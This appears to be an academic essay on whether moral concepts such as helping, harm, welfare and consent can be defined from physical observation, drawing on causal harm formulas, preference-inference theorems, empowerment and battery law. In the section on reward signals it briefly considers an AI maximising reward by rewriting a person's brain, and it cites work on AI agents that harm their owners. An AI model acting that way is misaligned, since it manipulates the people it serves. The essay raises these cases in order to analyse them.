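A learner with only physical concepts can represent the maze, the positions of the shapes and the effects of each move. Baker and Ullman's models also require specifying which shapes are agents, what each agent might want, and that agents pursue their goals fairly efficiently. With these additions, helping can be explicitly defined as promoting what an agent wants, whether or not it is good for the agent. What the agent wants can be represented by a reward function that assigns numbers to physical states, such as 1 for being on the flower and 0 for being anywhere else. An observer could therefore detect hindering without disapproving of it or having any concept of good and bad.

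Efficiency is the easiest of these additions to write down, as it takes one line of mathematics, and agency is harder. Baker and colleagues told their viewers that the dots were intelligent aliens, so the viewers didn't have to work out whether the dots were agents. They suggest that an observer could compare several explanations of a movement, including a goal-directed agent and an inanimate object, and keep the one that fits best. But this observer would already have the concept of an agent.

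In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) try to define agency using only causes and effects. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

The main example is a mouse on the middle of three icy squares. The cheese is on the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it heads left. If someone starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, the mouse will learn to head left instead.

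The test of this idea uses a structural causal model, a set of variables and equations used to predict what would happen if someone changed any variable from outside. This model also has a variable for each rule in the system, such as how slippery the ice is or how the mouse decides. An experimenter changes one rule at a time and checks whether another rule changes in response.

The test can also identify the cheese as the mouse's goal and the mouse's position as a means to it. If its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice. But it would still adapt to the location of the cheese even if getting the cheese led to nothing else.

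Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right agents and goals under several assumptions, including that agents always choose the best option available to them. Someone also has to decide what the variables are and how to change them, and a learner that sees only trajectories has no variable called "the mouse's decision". Even with suitable variables, the learner could not run the test on a film, because it cannot change what happens in one.

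Heider and Simmel's triangles were pieces of cardboard that someone moved between exposures. Cardboard does not adapt, so under this definition the agent is at most the cardboard together with the people who moved it. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat as an agent only in combination with the process that created it. The thermostat would not adapt if its heater started cooling the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this.

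Alex Flint has proposed a definition closer to pure physics, in which an optimising system is any physical system that reliably moves towards one of a few target arrangements. Applying this definition requires no experiments, but it seems to include a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Kenton and colleagues object that it doesn't specify which part of the system is the agent and which is its environment. An observer looking for helpers would need to know this, since helping involves one agent acting on another's goal.

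### Why behaviour does not settle what someone wants

Even an observer that can identify every agent may be wrong about what the agents want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner converts the reward function into a policy π = p(R), which specifies what the person does in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and only has to work out p and R, so more observation cannot help.

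Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because the agent's planner might not use it. A man who eats lunch at noon every day might want to do exactly what he does at each moment, and always do what he wants. He might instead hate everything he does and always choose the option he likes least, or he might want nothing and follow a fixed routine. All three explanations predict his behaviour perfectly.

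Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both p and R. Applying p to R reproduces the behaviour, so any such program must be at least roughly as long as the shortest program for the behaviour. The three strange explanations of the man's lunches need only a few more lines than that, so they are about as simple as possible. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of almost the same length, in which the person wants the exact opposite and plans against those wants.

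A sensible explanation is probably longer than the strange ones because it must include people's actual biases. For example, researchers found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and that the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this claim about length as a conjecture. The mirror-image result is more secure, since it requires only a programming language that can express a minus sign briefly. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, but they would already have to know which explanation that is.

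The goal an observer infers depends on how the observer assumes the agent plans. In the small grid with a gap in the wall, two steps up made A 97% likely. If the observer assumed that the agent favours longer routes, with a β of −1, the same two steps would make B 93% likely. A large agent that pushes a small one onto a flower could similarly be a competent helper or a hinderer that always does the opposite of what would serve its goal. Kenton and colleagues' test has the same problem. A mouse that reliably chose the square with less chance of cheese would also adapt whenever the cheese moved, so adapting shows that a mouse wants cheese only if we assume that agents choose well.

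Any reply has to use something besides behaviour and simplicity. One option is to specify particular biases, such as short-sightedness, and infer them along with the preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann cite several successful examples, but this works only for biases that someone has thought of. Another option is to treat apparent irrationality as the best use of limited thinking time in the environments where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult in practice, and object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

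A learner with physical concepts could also examine people's brains. The theorem concerns only behaviour, and a brain scan might rule out a planner that needs mechanisms the brain doesn't have. But the learner would still need some way to decide which brain activity counts as wanting.

People can judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, and call these normative assumptions. The assumption that β is positive is a very small one, and it is enough to infer the goals in most of the maze films. It is much less useful where people make systematic mistakes, because an observer who assumes efficiency will treat a repeated mistake as a preference.

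### Concepts the observer cannot represent

Some apparent mistakes arise because the person understands the situation differently from the observer. In the maze simulation by Rane and colleagues, a walker who did not notice the passable notches kept going to its less preferred goal. When 100 people were shown the routes and asked what each walker preferred, 70% answered correctly in this case, compared with 98% or 99% in the three easier ones. The preferences inferred by a program that accounted for the walker's concepts correlated with people's judgements at 0.97, compared with 0.76 for a program that did not. Those correlations come from only four cases, so the 70% is better evidence that people take other people's concepts into account.

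Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much an observer can lose by ignoring the actor's concepts:

γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × d.

R_max is the largest possible reward, d measures the greatest mismatch between the actor's model of the world and the real one, and γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before. With a γ of 0.9, a maximum reward of 1 and a mismatch of 0.1, the limit on lost reward is 9 out of a best possible total of 10, so almost all of the reward could be lost through a small misunderstanding.

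The researchers gave the successful program two ways to represent the maze, with and without notches, and it could choose between them. A learner with only physical concepts faces a harder problem, because people make distinctions that it cannot represent. If it watched people walk around a lawn they could easily cross, it might conclude that they dislike grass, but it could not consider that they think the lawn belongs to someone else. Its predictions would be accurate until the owner gave people permission to cross.

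People also care about many things they never get a chance to act on. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in the bedroom, which most people have never had to demonstrate. It proposes inferring values from other values as well as from behaviour. Someone who values health and knows that scorpions sting will not want one nearby. The value of an outcome is then its worth in itself plus the difference it makes to the chances of other things the person values.

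De Font-Reaulx's main example is vaccination, illustrated here with made-up numbers. Suppose a woman rates having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes that a vaccine would cut her risk from 10% to 4%. The vaccine then raises her expected value from −10 to −4, so it is worth 6 to her even if she gets nothing else from it. A standard program given data on her getting the injection might infer that she enjoys being vaccinated, and would learn nothing about her attitude to flu.

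This improves on a bare ranking of outcomes because it records why a person wants something. De Font-Reaulx also argues that human values are not irreducibly complex, since so many of them follow from others. But the argument doesn't show that the list of basic values is short. De Font-Reaulx's examples of things people value include free speech, the survival of tigers and Liverpool scoring, and it is hard to see what more basic value all three would serve. The method also has to start with the woman's beliefs and at least some of her basic values, so it faces the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Her beliefs may also be false, and De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help someone smoke if they want to only because they believe it is harmless.

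## Harm and welfare: causal definitions and what they assume

If helping someone means promoting what they want, then fetching a cigarette for a smoker is helping. It may also harm the smoker, because harm depends on how well off people are. According to the counterfactual comparative account, the most widely accepted definition in philosophy, an act harms someone if and only if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. In the doorway scene, A has not harmed B overall if B would otherwise have died in the smoke, but A has harmed B if the flat was safe.

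Computer scientists have worked out how to calculate what would have happened without an act. They have made much less progress on defining "better off", which their formulas take as an input.

### Calculating what would have happened

The calculation uses a structural causal model, as Kenton and colleagues' test for agents does. The model contains variables that an observer can measure, such as treatment and recovery, and background variables that the observer usually can't, such as a patient's genes. Each measurable variable has an equation that computes its value from its direct causes and the background variables. To represent someone forcing a variable X to take the value x, written do(X = x), the modeller replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged.

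Such a model can answer questions about a particular patient. The modeller uses what actually happened to narrow down the patient's background, then changes the treatment, keeps the background the same, and reruns the equations.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, used this procedure to turn the comparative account into a formula. If someone takes action a in circumstances x and the outcome is y, the harm is

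h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)},

where the sum runs over every outcome y* that might have happened instead. The symbol ā stands for a default action, such as giving no treatment, and Y_ā is the outcome it would have led to. U is the utility function of the person affected. Taking the maximum with zero means that only cases where the person would have been better off add to the harm. Swapping the two utilities gives a matching formula for benefit.

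The main example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Patients differ in three independent ways: 50% are robust enough to recover without treatment, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% have a fatal allergy to treatment 2. Treatment 1 fails only in patients who are both resistant and not robust, so its survival rate is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Treatment 2 cures everyone without the allergy and kills everyone with it, so its survival rate is also 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

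Suppose survival has a utility of 1, death has a utility of 0, and the default is no treatment. The expected harm is then the probability that a patient dies after treatment but would have lived without it.

| Out of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Live, and would have lived untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Live, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 10 |
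| Die, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |

The patients who die after treatment 1 were not robust and would have died anyway, so the harm is 0. Treatment 2 kills patients who are both robust and allergic, so the harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The formula also applies to a single death. If a patient dies after treatment 2, there is a 50% chance that the patient was robust, so the harm is 0.5. Since 20% of patients die, the average over all patients is again 0.1.

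Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both treatments, which is how much each one raises the survival rate. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the difference in expected utility between an action and the default. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore has no reason to prefer treatment 1. They propose that the agent maximise U − λh instead, where λ is its aversion to harm. They applied this objective to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, based on trial data, and found that a slightly lower dose could reduce harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the drug's effect.

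Penalising bad outcomes would be simpler, but it does not reliably produce the same caution. Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, maximising any objective that depends only on the action, circumstances and actual outcome will lead to needlessly harmful actions after some change in the environment.

But the approach requires a lot of causal knowledge. A clinical trial would find survival rates of 50% without treatment and 80% with either treatment, so it could not show which treatment harms people. On the trial data alone, the harm from each could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) shows how to make decisions with such bounds, by dividing a treatment's average effect by the greatest harm the data allow. The result is the largest λ at which the treatment is certain to be justified, which here is 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5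 for both treatments. For systems that advise human experts, *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) also objects that a designer would have to deploy the system to estimate harm as Richens and colleagues define it, and deploying it might cause that harm.

### A default utility instead of a default action

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives a yes-or-no definition of harm. The modeller assigns a utility to each outcome and sets a default utility, roughly what the person could reasonably expect. An act harms someone if the outcome's utility is below the default and the act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. The harm is strict if that alternative would not have led to an even worse outcome.

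"Caused" has a technical meaning here. Ordinary counterfactual reasoning changes the act and lets everything else follow from that change. Beckers and colleagues allow the modeller to change the act while holding some other facts as they actually were, and they count the act as a cause if the outcome then improves. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) extends this notion of causation to any model that defines counterfactuals, including models in which beliefs can be causes or effects.

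Holding facts fixed matters in cases of pre-emption, where one cause of a bad outcome acts just before another would have. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so on the simple comparative account the heart attack did not harm him. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. Given that fact, he would have lived if he had not had the heart attack, so the heart attack harmed him.

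Richens and colleagues handle pre-emption by counting only some causal paths. In their example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them. Richens and colleagues ignore the path by which Alice's theft prevents Eve's, and conclude that Alice harmed Bob. Beckers and colleagues object that there is no rule for choosing the paths, so a modeller can choose them to get the answer they want.

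Richens and colleagues reply with two cases that have the same causal model. In one, a thief steals a dollar from Bob, which prevents a better thief from taking two. In the other, Alice shoots Bob, whom Eve has captured and is about to torture to death. Most people would say that the thief harmed Bob, but many would say that Alice did not. Richens and colleagues conclude that asking whether an act harmed someone is ambiguous, because it can mean the act's direct harm or its total harm. That seems right, but it leaves a problem for a learner with only physical concepts, because the equations do not indicate which kind of harm people have in mind. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) works out what can be learned from data about harm along particular paths, but someone still has to decide which paths matter.

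### Gifts, tips and duties

The simple account also has trouble separating harm from a failure to benefit. Batman considers giving Robin some golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the simple account counts this as harm, but few people would say that Batman harmed him. Richens and colleagues avoid this conclusion by treating not giving the clubs as the default action, and Beckers and colleagues avoid it by setting the default utility to that of not having them.

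The right default can change while the physical events stay the same. If Batman is a professional golfer who has bought his caddy, Robin, new clubs at the start of every season, then keeping this year's clubs for himself plausibly does harm Robin. Beckers and colleagues make the same point about tipping. Leaving no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in much of Europe.

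Harm by omission works similarly. Suppose a patient dies because nobody treated them. According to Richens and colleagues, a doctor whose guidelines required treatment harmed the patient, because the doctor's default was to treat, while a passing stranger who also did nothing only failed to help.

Each group has found apparent counterexamples to the other's definition. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who prescribes the standard drug to a patient with a rare and severe allergy to it. If prescribing that drug is the default action, Richens and colleagues' formula gives a harm of zero. Richens and colleagues answer that a default is only a baseline for comparison and need not be what a good doctor would do, so the modeller should compare the drug with no treatment. This gives the right result, but only because the modeller uses prior knowledge of that result to choose the baseline.

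In the opposite direction, Richens and colleagues describe a soldier drowning in a river with two enemy sharpshooters nearby. One will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. The officer could not have saved him. But if we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer harmed the soldier on Beckers and colleagues' definition, which is a real drawback of their flexible notion of causation.

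These disputes rely on intuitions about who harmed whom, which may partly be intuitions about blame. *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026), which formalises a psychological theory of moral judgement, describes people as treating suffering as evidence that someone intended it. People also judge a failed murder more severely than an accidental killing. A definition that matched every intuition might therefore define wrongdoing instead of harm.

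The answer also depends on which alternatives the modeller includes. In another of Beckers and colleagues' examples, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, and injures its driver, Bob. If the only alternative in the model is to do nothing, which would have hurt Bob much more badly, the harm is not strict. Bob insists that he could have swerved to safety if the car had alerted him. If he is right, adding "alert Bob" to the model makes the harm strict. Beckers and colleagues claim only to identify the source of this disagreement, not to resolve it.

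### Criticism from probability and statistics

In *Counterfactual Harm*, a reply to this line of work, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) show that comparing treatments by the number of patients they harm can produce a circular ranking, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A. They invent three options for latent tuberculosis, with outcomes that almost anyone would rank in the same order, from worst to best: death, extensively drug-resistant disease, multidrug-resistant disease, latent disease, a cure with side effects and a cure without them.

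| | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse outcome | death (1/6) | extensively resistant (1/2) | multidrug-resistant (5/6) |
| Better outcome | latent disease (5/6) | cure with side effects (1/2) | cure without side effects (1/6) |
| Average utility, first scale | 4.2 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Average utility, second scale | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

Strong antibiotics leave at most half of patients worse off than no treatment would, and weak antibiotics leave at most half worse off than strong ones would. A doctor who switches whenever a new treatment benefits at least as many patients as it harms would therefore end up prescribing weak antibiotics, even though at least two-thirds of patients do worse with them than with no treatment.

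This is a good argument against counting harmed patients without considering how badly each is harmed. It does not affect the formula by Richens and colleagues, which weights each harm by its size. If the default stays the same, every treatment gets a single score, so the ranking of treatments cannot be circular.

The last two rows of the table are more troubling because they rank the treatments in opposite orders, even though both utility scales run from 0 for death to 10 for a full cure and rank the outcomes in the same order. The scales differ in how much worse than a cure they rate drug-resistant and latent disease. Sawant and Stensrud report that a suitable scale can produce any ranking of the three treatments. People who agree completely about which outcomes are better may therefore still disagree about which treatment is better.

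They recommend calling a treatment harmful if it lowers average utility compared with standard care, which a trial can measure directly. The drawback is that Richens and colleagues' two treatments are equally good by this measure. In an earlier exchange, Sarvet and Stensrud argue in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) that the two approaches lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial settings. For example, if doctors could test for the allergy, they would avoid giving treatment 2 to allergic patients under either approach. The two approaches lead to different decisions when nobody can tell in advance who will die.

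A different objection concerns pure chance. Gelman and Mikhaeil, in *Russian roulette* (2024), consider a person who must play with one of two guns, each holding one bullet. One gun has six chambers and the other seven, so the second is safer. Suppose the six-chamber gun is the default and the two spins are independent. Switching guns has a 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42 chance of saving a player who would have died, and a 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 chance of killing a player who would have lived. Anyone who gives harm more than 1.2 times the weight of benefit should then keep the more dangerous gun.

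Gelman and Mikhaeil suggest treating each gun's result as a chance of survival, not a fixed fact about the player. Switching is then better because it raises that chance from 5/6 to 6/7. This makes sense for a spinning cylinder, since there may be no fact about whether the other gun would have fired. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) develops a general theory of counterfactuals that does not assume determinism. The allergy example is different because a patient's allergy exists before anyone chooses a treatment.

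*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) defends giving harm extra weight by applying the same numbers to a bail decision. If a judge releases people who have been arrested, 83% are not arrested again, compared with 86% if the judge demands cash bail. Choosing release no longer looks absurd. But an ordinary utility function could also favour release if it included the cost of bail to the person who pays it, so the example doesn't show that the extra weight is needed.

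### What the formulas take as given

Neither definition includes a test for who can be harmed. If U measured how green a lawn is, the formula would calculate how much a drought harms the lawn. Someone has to decide which physical systems have welfare, and this is difficult even for people who know all the physics. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that some AI systems may already have wellbeing and could therefore be harmed, and that uncertainty about this may never go away.

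The default also comes from outside the causal definition. Each candidate available to a learner with only physical concepts fails in some cases. If the default is doing nothing, a surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation harms no one. If it is whatever usually happens, a man who beats his son every day does the boy no harm by beating him today.

The remaining candidate for the default is the state of things beforehand. *Owner-Harm* (2026), which concerns AI agents that damage the interests of the people who deploy them, defines an agent as harming its owner if its actions help cause a change that leaves the owner's utility lower than at the start. But an agent that rescues half the files from a failing disk also leaves its owner with less than before. In many of the examples above, the right default seems to be what someone is owed or entitled to expect, and entitlement is itself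 a value concept.

Harm can be defined without a default. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the definition of harm to sequences of decisions and compares the available actions with one another. If one of two actions is better on average, its harm rate is the proportion of people who would have done better with the other.

A measure of people's welfare is harder to avoid. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes a numerical outcome for each person. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), which tries to bound the harm that an AI system might expect to cause, assumes that experimenters can record a utility with two possible values. These simplifications are reasonable in a paper about causation, but they assume the measure of welfare that a learner with only physical concepts lacks.

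### Theories of welfare

Philosophers usually divide theories of welfare into hedonist, desire-satisfaction and objective-list theories. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) lists all three in a discussion of what might harm an AI system.

According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. This is the most promising theory for a physical definition, since pleasure and pain plausibly depend on what the brain is doing. Sotala cites evidence that liking and wanting involve distinct brain processes, and that experimenters can suppress one without affecting the other. Rats normally dislike an intensely salty taste but start to like it when their bodies lack salt, so pleasure can't be identified with any particular stimulus. A learner might track the brain process behind liking once it knew which process that was. But the researchers who found that process already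 had the concept of liking and used it to guide their search.

The classic counterexample to hedonism is the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give people any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank. Many people would refuse to plug in for life, which suggests that they care about more than how their lives feel. Hedonists can reply that these people may distrust the machine or simply be attached to the lives they have.

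On the desire-satisfaction theory, people are well off if they get what they want. A reward function can represent those wants, although behaviour alone does not determine which function is right. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a counterexample to the theory in which someone meets a sick stranger on a train, hopes that the stranger recovers, and never meets them again. If the stranger recovers, the traveller's wish comes true, but it is hard to believe that the traveller's own life goes any better.

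Defenders of the theory usually count only desires that concern a person's own life and that the person would still have if fully informed. These restrictions deal with the case of the stranger, and with smokers who believe that smoking is harmless. They also make the theory much harder to state in physical terms, because informing someone and manipulating them both change what the person wants by changing their brain, and a physical definition must distinguish the two.

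*Beyond Mimicry* attributes to Hyvärinen a theory that avoids this difficulty by defining suffering as the frustration of failing to reach a goal because of limited resources. A computer could calculate this frustration, but a chess program that loses because it ran out of time would then be suffering, unless the definition covers only some systems with goals.

Objective-list theories hold that certain things are good or bad for people whatever they feel or want. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) combines the counterfactual comparative account with a list of basic harms that includes reduced emotional wellbeing, deception, death, and inequality in wellbeing between people. A learner with only physical concepts could probably learn to detect death, but it would need a concept of belief to recognise deception, and it would already need to measure wellbeing to detect inequality in it.

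The usual objection to defining welfare by a list of goods is that a person could have everything on the list, such as health, knowledge and friends, and be miserable. One can answer by adding enjoyment to the list. Lists also have the practical advantage that people can check them item by item, and they explain why someone who is happily deceived may still be badly off. However, the theory gives a learner no way to extend the list. A learner that knew only that death and deception count as harms could not work out whether loneliness does too.

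### Physical stand-ins

A designer who can't define welfare might look for something physical that usually accompanies it. The most obvious candidate is an intact body. Richens and colleagues quote the philosopher Elizabeth Harman's definition of harming people as causing them pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death. Most of these are conditions of the body, and a learner could at least detect torn tissue and broken bones.

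Defining harm as bodily damage leaves out theft, fraud and imprisonment. Richens and colleagues give the example of someone who wins the lottery and loses half the money to a thief, and who is harmed despite being healthy and rich. The definition also counts every surgeon's incision as harm. The argument for using it anyway is that bodily damage is hardly ever good in itself, so a robot that avoided causing any would make few serious mistakes around people, and designers could then list the exceptions. Legal rules on harmful contact also start from the body, although consent affects what they forbid.

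Homeostasis is the body's tendency to keep its temperature, blood sugar and other quantities within certain ranges. As a measure of welfare, it has an advantage over a list of injuries because a learner could discover the ranges itself by observing which changes the body corrects. But someone could stay within these ranges while unconscious on life support for decades, and a runner can be happy while pushing several of these quantities far from their resting values. Homeostasis works better as a minimum condition for welfare, because a person whose body stays far outside these ranges for long will die. The learner would still need to know which systems count, since a heated room with a thermostat also corrects changes in its temperature.

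Reward signals are closer to how people come to value things. Humans find events such as tissue damage and hunger unpleasant, and learn to avoid whatever causes them. Sotala suggests that human values are concepts that people associate with past rewards, and that an AI could begin by mapping a particular person's sources of reward.

If the AI simply maximised reward, however, its best plan might be to rewrite the person's brain so that everything felt rewarding. Sotala proposes that the AI check whether the person, judging by their existing values, would approve of the rewriting, and not do it if they would not. With this sensible safeguard, the size of the reward no longer determines what is good for the person.

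### Empowerment

Empowerment is the most carefully developed of these stand-ins. It measures how much agents can affect their own future, and its definition does not mention goals, pleasure or value:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s).

Here s is the current state, A is the agent's next action or series of actions, and S′ is the state that follows. The mutual information I measures how many bits the actions provide about S′. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. Someone in a room with four doors that lead to different places has an empowerment of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If another person locks all four doors, their empowerment falls to zero, because every attempt to leave ends in the same room.

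An assistant can increase a person's empowerment without knowing what the person wants. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects other people by simulating grids containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. The assistant learned to maximise the user's empowerment and ignored the bystander's. In 27% to 96% of the randomly generated grids, depending on the conditions, the bystander had less empowerment than with a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random.

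The result depended strongly on the assistant's objective, even in grids with the same layout, and more capable assistants did not always do more damage. This suggests that a better objective could prevent much of the loss. But it also shows that empowering one person is no substitute for a theory of harm, because someone has to decide how to weigh the user's options against the bystander's. The reference assistant has the same role as the default action in the formula for harm.

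For practical reasons, Yang and colleagues used a variant called effective empowerment. It leaves out the maximum and uses the actions that people actually tend to take:

E(s) = I(A₀, …, A_H₋₁; S_H | S₀ = s),

where H is the number of steps ahead. This variant has an odd consequence. A man who always leaves by the same door has an effective empowerment of zero even if all four are open, because his actions never vary and so carry no information. The original definition gives him the full 2 bits.

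Neither version matches welfare very well. Giving a toddler a loaded gun greatly increases what the child can do, but it also puts the child in danger. A nun who has taken lifelong vows may be flourishing despite having given up many options, and a patient who is free to go anywhere may be in constant pain.

Empowerment is easier to defend as a safeguard. An assistant that does not know what people want is less likely to do lasting damage if it leaves them able to choose for themselves and to undo its mistakes. A measure of empowerment can also detect losses that other measures miss, such as when a bystander still gets to all the usual places but only because the assistant takes them there. A measure of which places remain reachable would show no change in that case.

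### Starting from mammalian emotions

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, propose starting a learner with a rough idea of welfare and letting it fill in the details by observation. They informally divide human values into values that all mammals share, human cognition, and several thousand years of culture. For the shared values, they use Panksepp and Biven's list of seven emotional systems in the mammalian brain: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play.

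Most of these systems have known locations. Fear, for example, involves central parts of the amygdala and parts of the hypothalamus and periaqueductal gray, though play is harder to locate. A learner with only physical concepts could in principle observe activity in these regions, so the list comes closer than most theories of welfare to something it could use.

But knowing which system is active would not tell the learner whether things were going well or badly. Sarma and Hay note that seeking can lead to good or bad feelings, and that rage is usually unpleasant but can come with a sense of triumph. Grief is painful, yet few people would want a drug that prevented them from grieving for their parents.

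Sarma and Hay treat mammalian values as a first guess at human values, not as identical to them, and expect the learner to refine that guess by watching people. They argue that a better first guess would let it learn from fewer examples and do less damage while learning. This is plausible, and starting from mammalian values would also rule out some of the stranger explanations of human behaviour, such as that people hate everything they do. But the learner would not have worked out from physics that these seven circuits matter, because people who know from their own lives what fear and grief are like would have told it.

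## Consent: why the same movement can be an examination or an assault

A nurse presses on a patient's abdomen, and the patient leaves unhurt. If the patient had refused the examination, the same movements would be an assault, even if they left no mark. A measure of welfare might not distinguish the two cases, because touching a patient under anaesthetic without permission could leave them no worse off.

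The most explicit attempt to build a moral concept from bodily movement starts with the law on such contact. The legal scholar John Mikhail (2013), in *Any Animal Whatever*, analyses harmful battery, roughly the wrong of deliberately causing someone a harmful bodily contact. The analysis relies on the Restatements of Torts, in which the American Law Institute summarises the law on civil wrongs. The first Restatement, from the 1930s, gives a formula with five elements:

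harmful battery = [act, intention, harmful contact, no consent, no privilege].

The intention must be to cause a harmful or offensive contact. A privilege is a permission to use force, as in self-defence or a lawful arrest. Battery requires all five elements, so neither a boxer who breaks an opponent's nose within the rules nor a driver whose brakes fail commits it.

### Reducing the elements

Mikhail replaces two of these elements with simpler ones. An act becomes a voluntary movement of the body and nothing more. If a woman shoots a rival, her act is the movement of her hand, and the bullet's flight and the wound are consequences of it. Intention becomes either a goal or a belief, because American law treats people as intending whatever they are practically certain their act will cause. This gives two short formulas:

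[voluntary motion, goal of harmful or offensive contact, harmful contact]

[voluntary motion, belief that harmful or offensive contact will follow, harmful contact]

Mikhail distinguishes intending a result from being practically certain that it will happen, because the legal usage, which counts both as intent, is odd. Under that usage, a golfer who tries to hit a ball across a pond, while practically certain that it will fall in, intends to lose the ball.

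Neither short formula mentions consent or privilege. In this they follow the second Restatement (1965), whose definition of battery covers only the basic case and leaves possible defences to other sections. *Any Animal Whatever* (2014), the version of Mikhail's article published in the journal *Ethics*, argues that humans and other animals may share the elements of the basic case, while at least some of the justifications seem to be uniquely human. This is less encouraging for a learner with only physical concepts, because the short formulas come close to physical descriptions by omitting consent and privilege, which distinguish a surgeon from an attacker with a knife.

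| Element | What it requires | Kind of fact |
|---|---|---|
| Act | a bodily movement that is voluntary | physical, but "voluntary" is psychological |
| Intention | a goal or a belief | psychological |
| Contact | touching people or things closely attached to them | physical |
| Harmful | impairment of the body, pain or illness | mostly physical, but pain is psychological |
| Offensive | an affront to a reasonable sense of dignity | normative, and dependent on custom |
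| No consent | the person has not agreed | psychological, social and normative |
| No privilege | nothing else permits the force | normative |

Even the physical entries need more explanation. Mikhail leaves "voluntary" undefined and assumes that people see one another's movements as freely chosen. The law also defines "contact" broadly. Kicking the horse that someone is riding counts, and so does snatching a cup from someone's hand. A child who pulls a chair away as an elderly woman sits down can commit battery without touching her, because her hitting the ground counts as contact. But waving an arm pushes air molecules into people nearby, and no court would call that battery. Mikhail explains this by saying that the law presupposes intuitive physics. A learner that thinks in terms of particles would have to be given this limit.

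"Offensive" is even further from physics. Under the Restatement, a contact is offensive if it would offend an ordinary person's reasonable sense of dignity, as judged by the social customs of the time and place. Mikhail admits that this is circular and rather vague. A new acquaintance's kiss on the cheek is a normal greeting in Paris but could be an affront in Tokyo, and no measurement of the kiss would reveal the difference. Even a learner that cares only about harm can't ignore offence, because a man who flicks a glove at a rival's face as an insult and accidentally injures an eye commits harmful battery, although he intended only an offensive contact.

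### From a story to a moral structure

People who read about a runaway train are not told which events count as battery. Mikhail's theory therefore includes conversion rules, which turn a description of events into a structure that moral rules can apply to.

The reader first finds the temporal structure by putting the events in order. The reader then finds the causal structure by splitting verbs such as "kill" into an act and the death it causes, and linking the events into chains. Moral structure comes from labelling effects as good or bad. A person's death is bad, and preventing something bad is good. The reader then works out the intentional structure by assuming that the agent is aiming at the good effect, unless evidence suggests otherwise. Events on the causal path to that effect are means, and bad effects off the path are side effects. Finally, the reader classifies events as batteries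 or homicides and applies the prohibitions on them.

The order of these steps matters for a learner with only physical concepts, because Mikhail's reader uses the labels "good" and "bad" to work out what the agent is trying to do, and so relies on values before asking whether the act is permitted. In the maze studies by Baker and colleagues, by contrast, an observer could infer a goal from efficient movement without judging anything good or bad.

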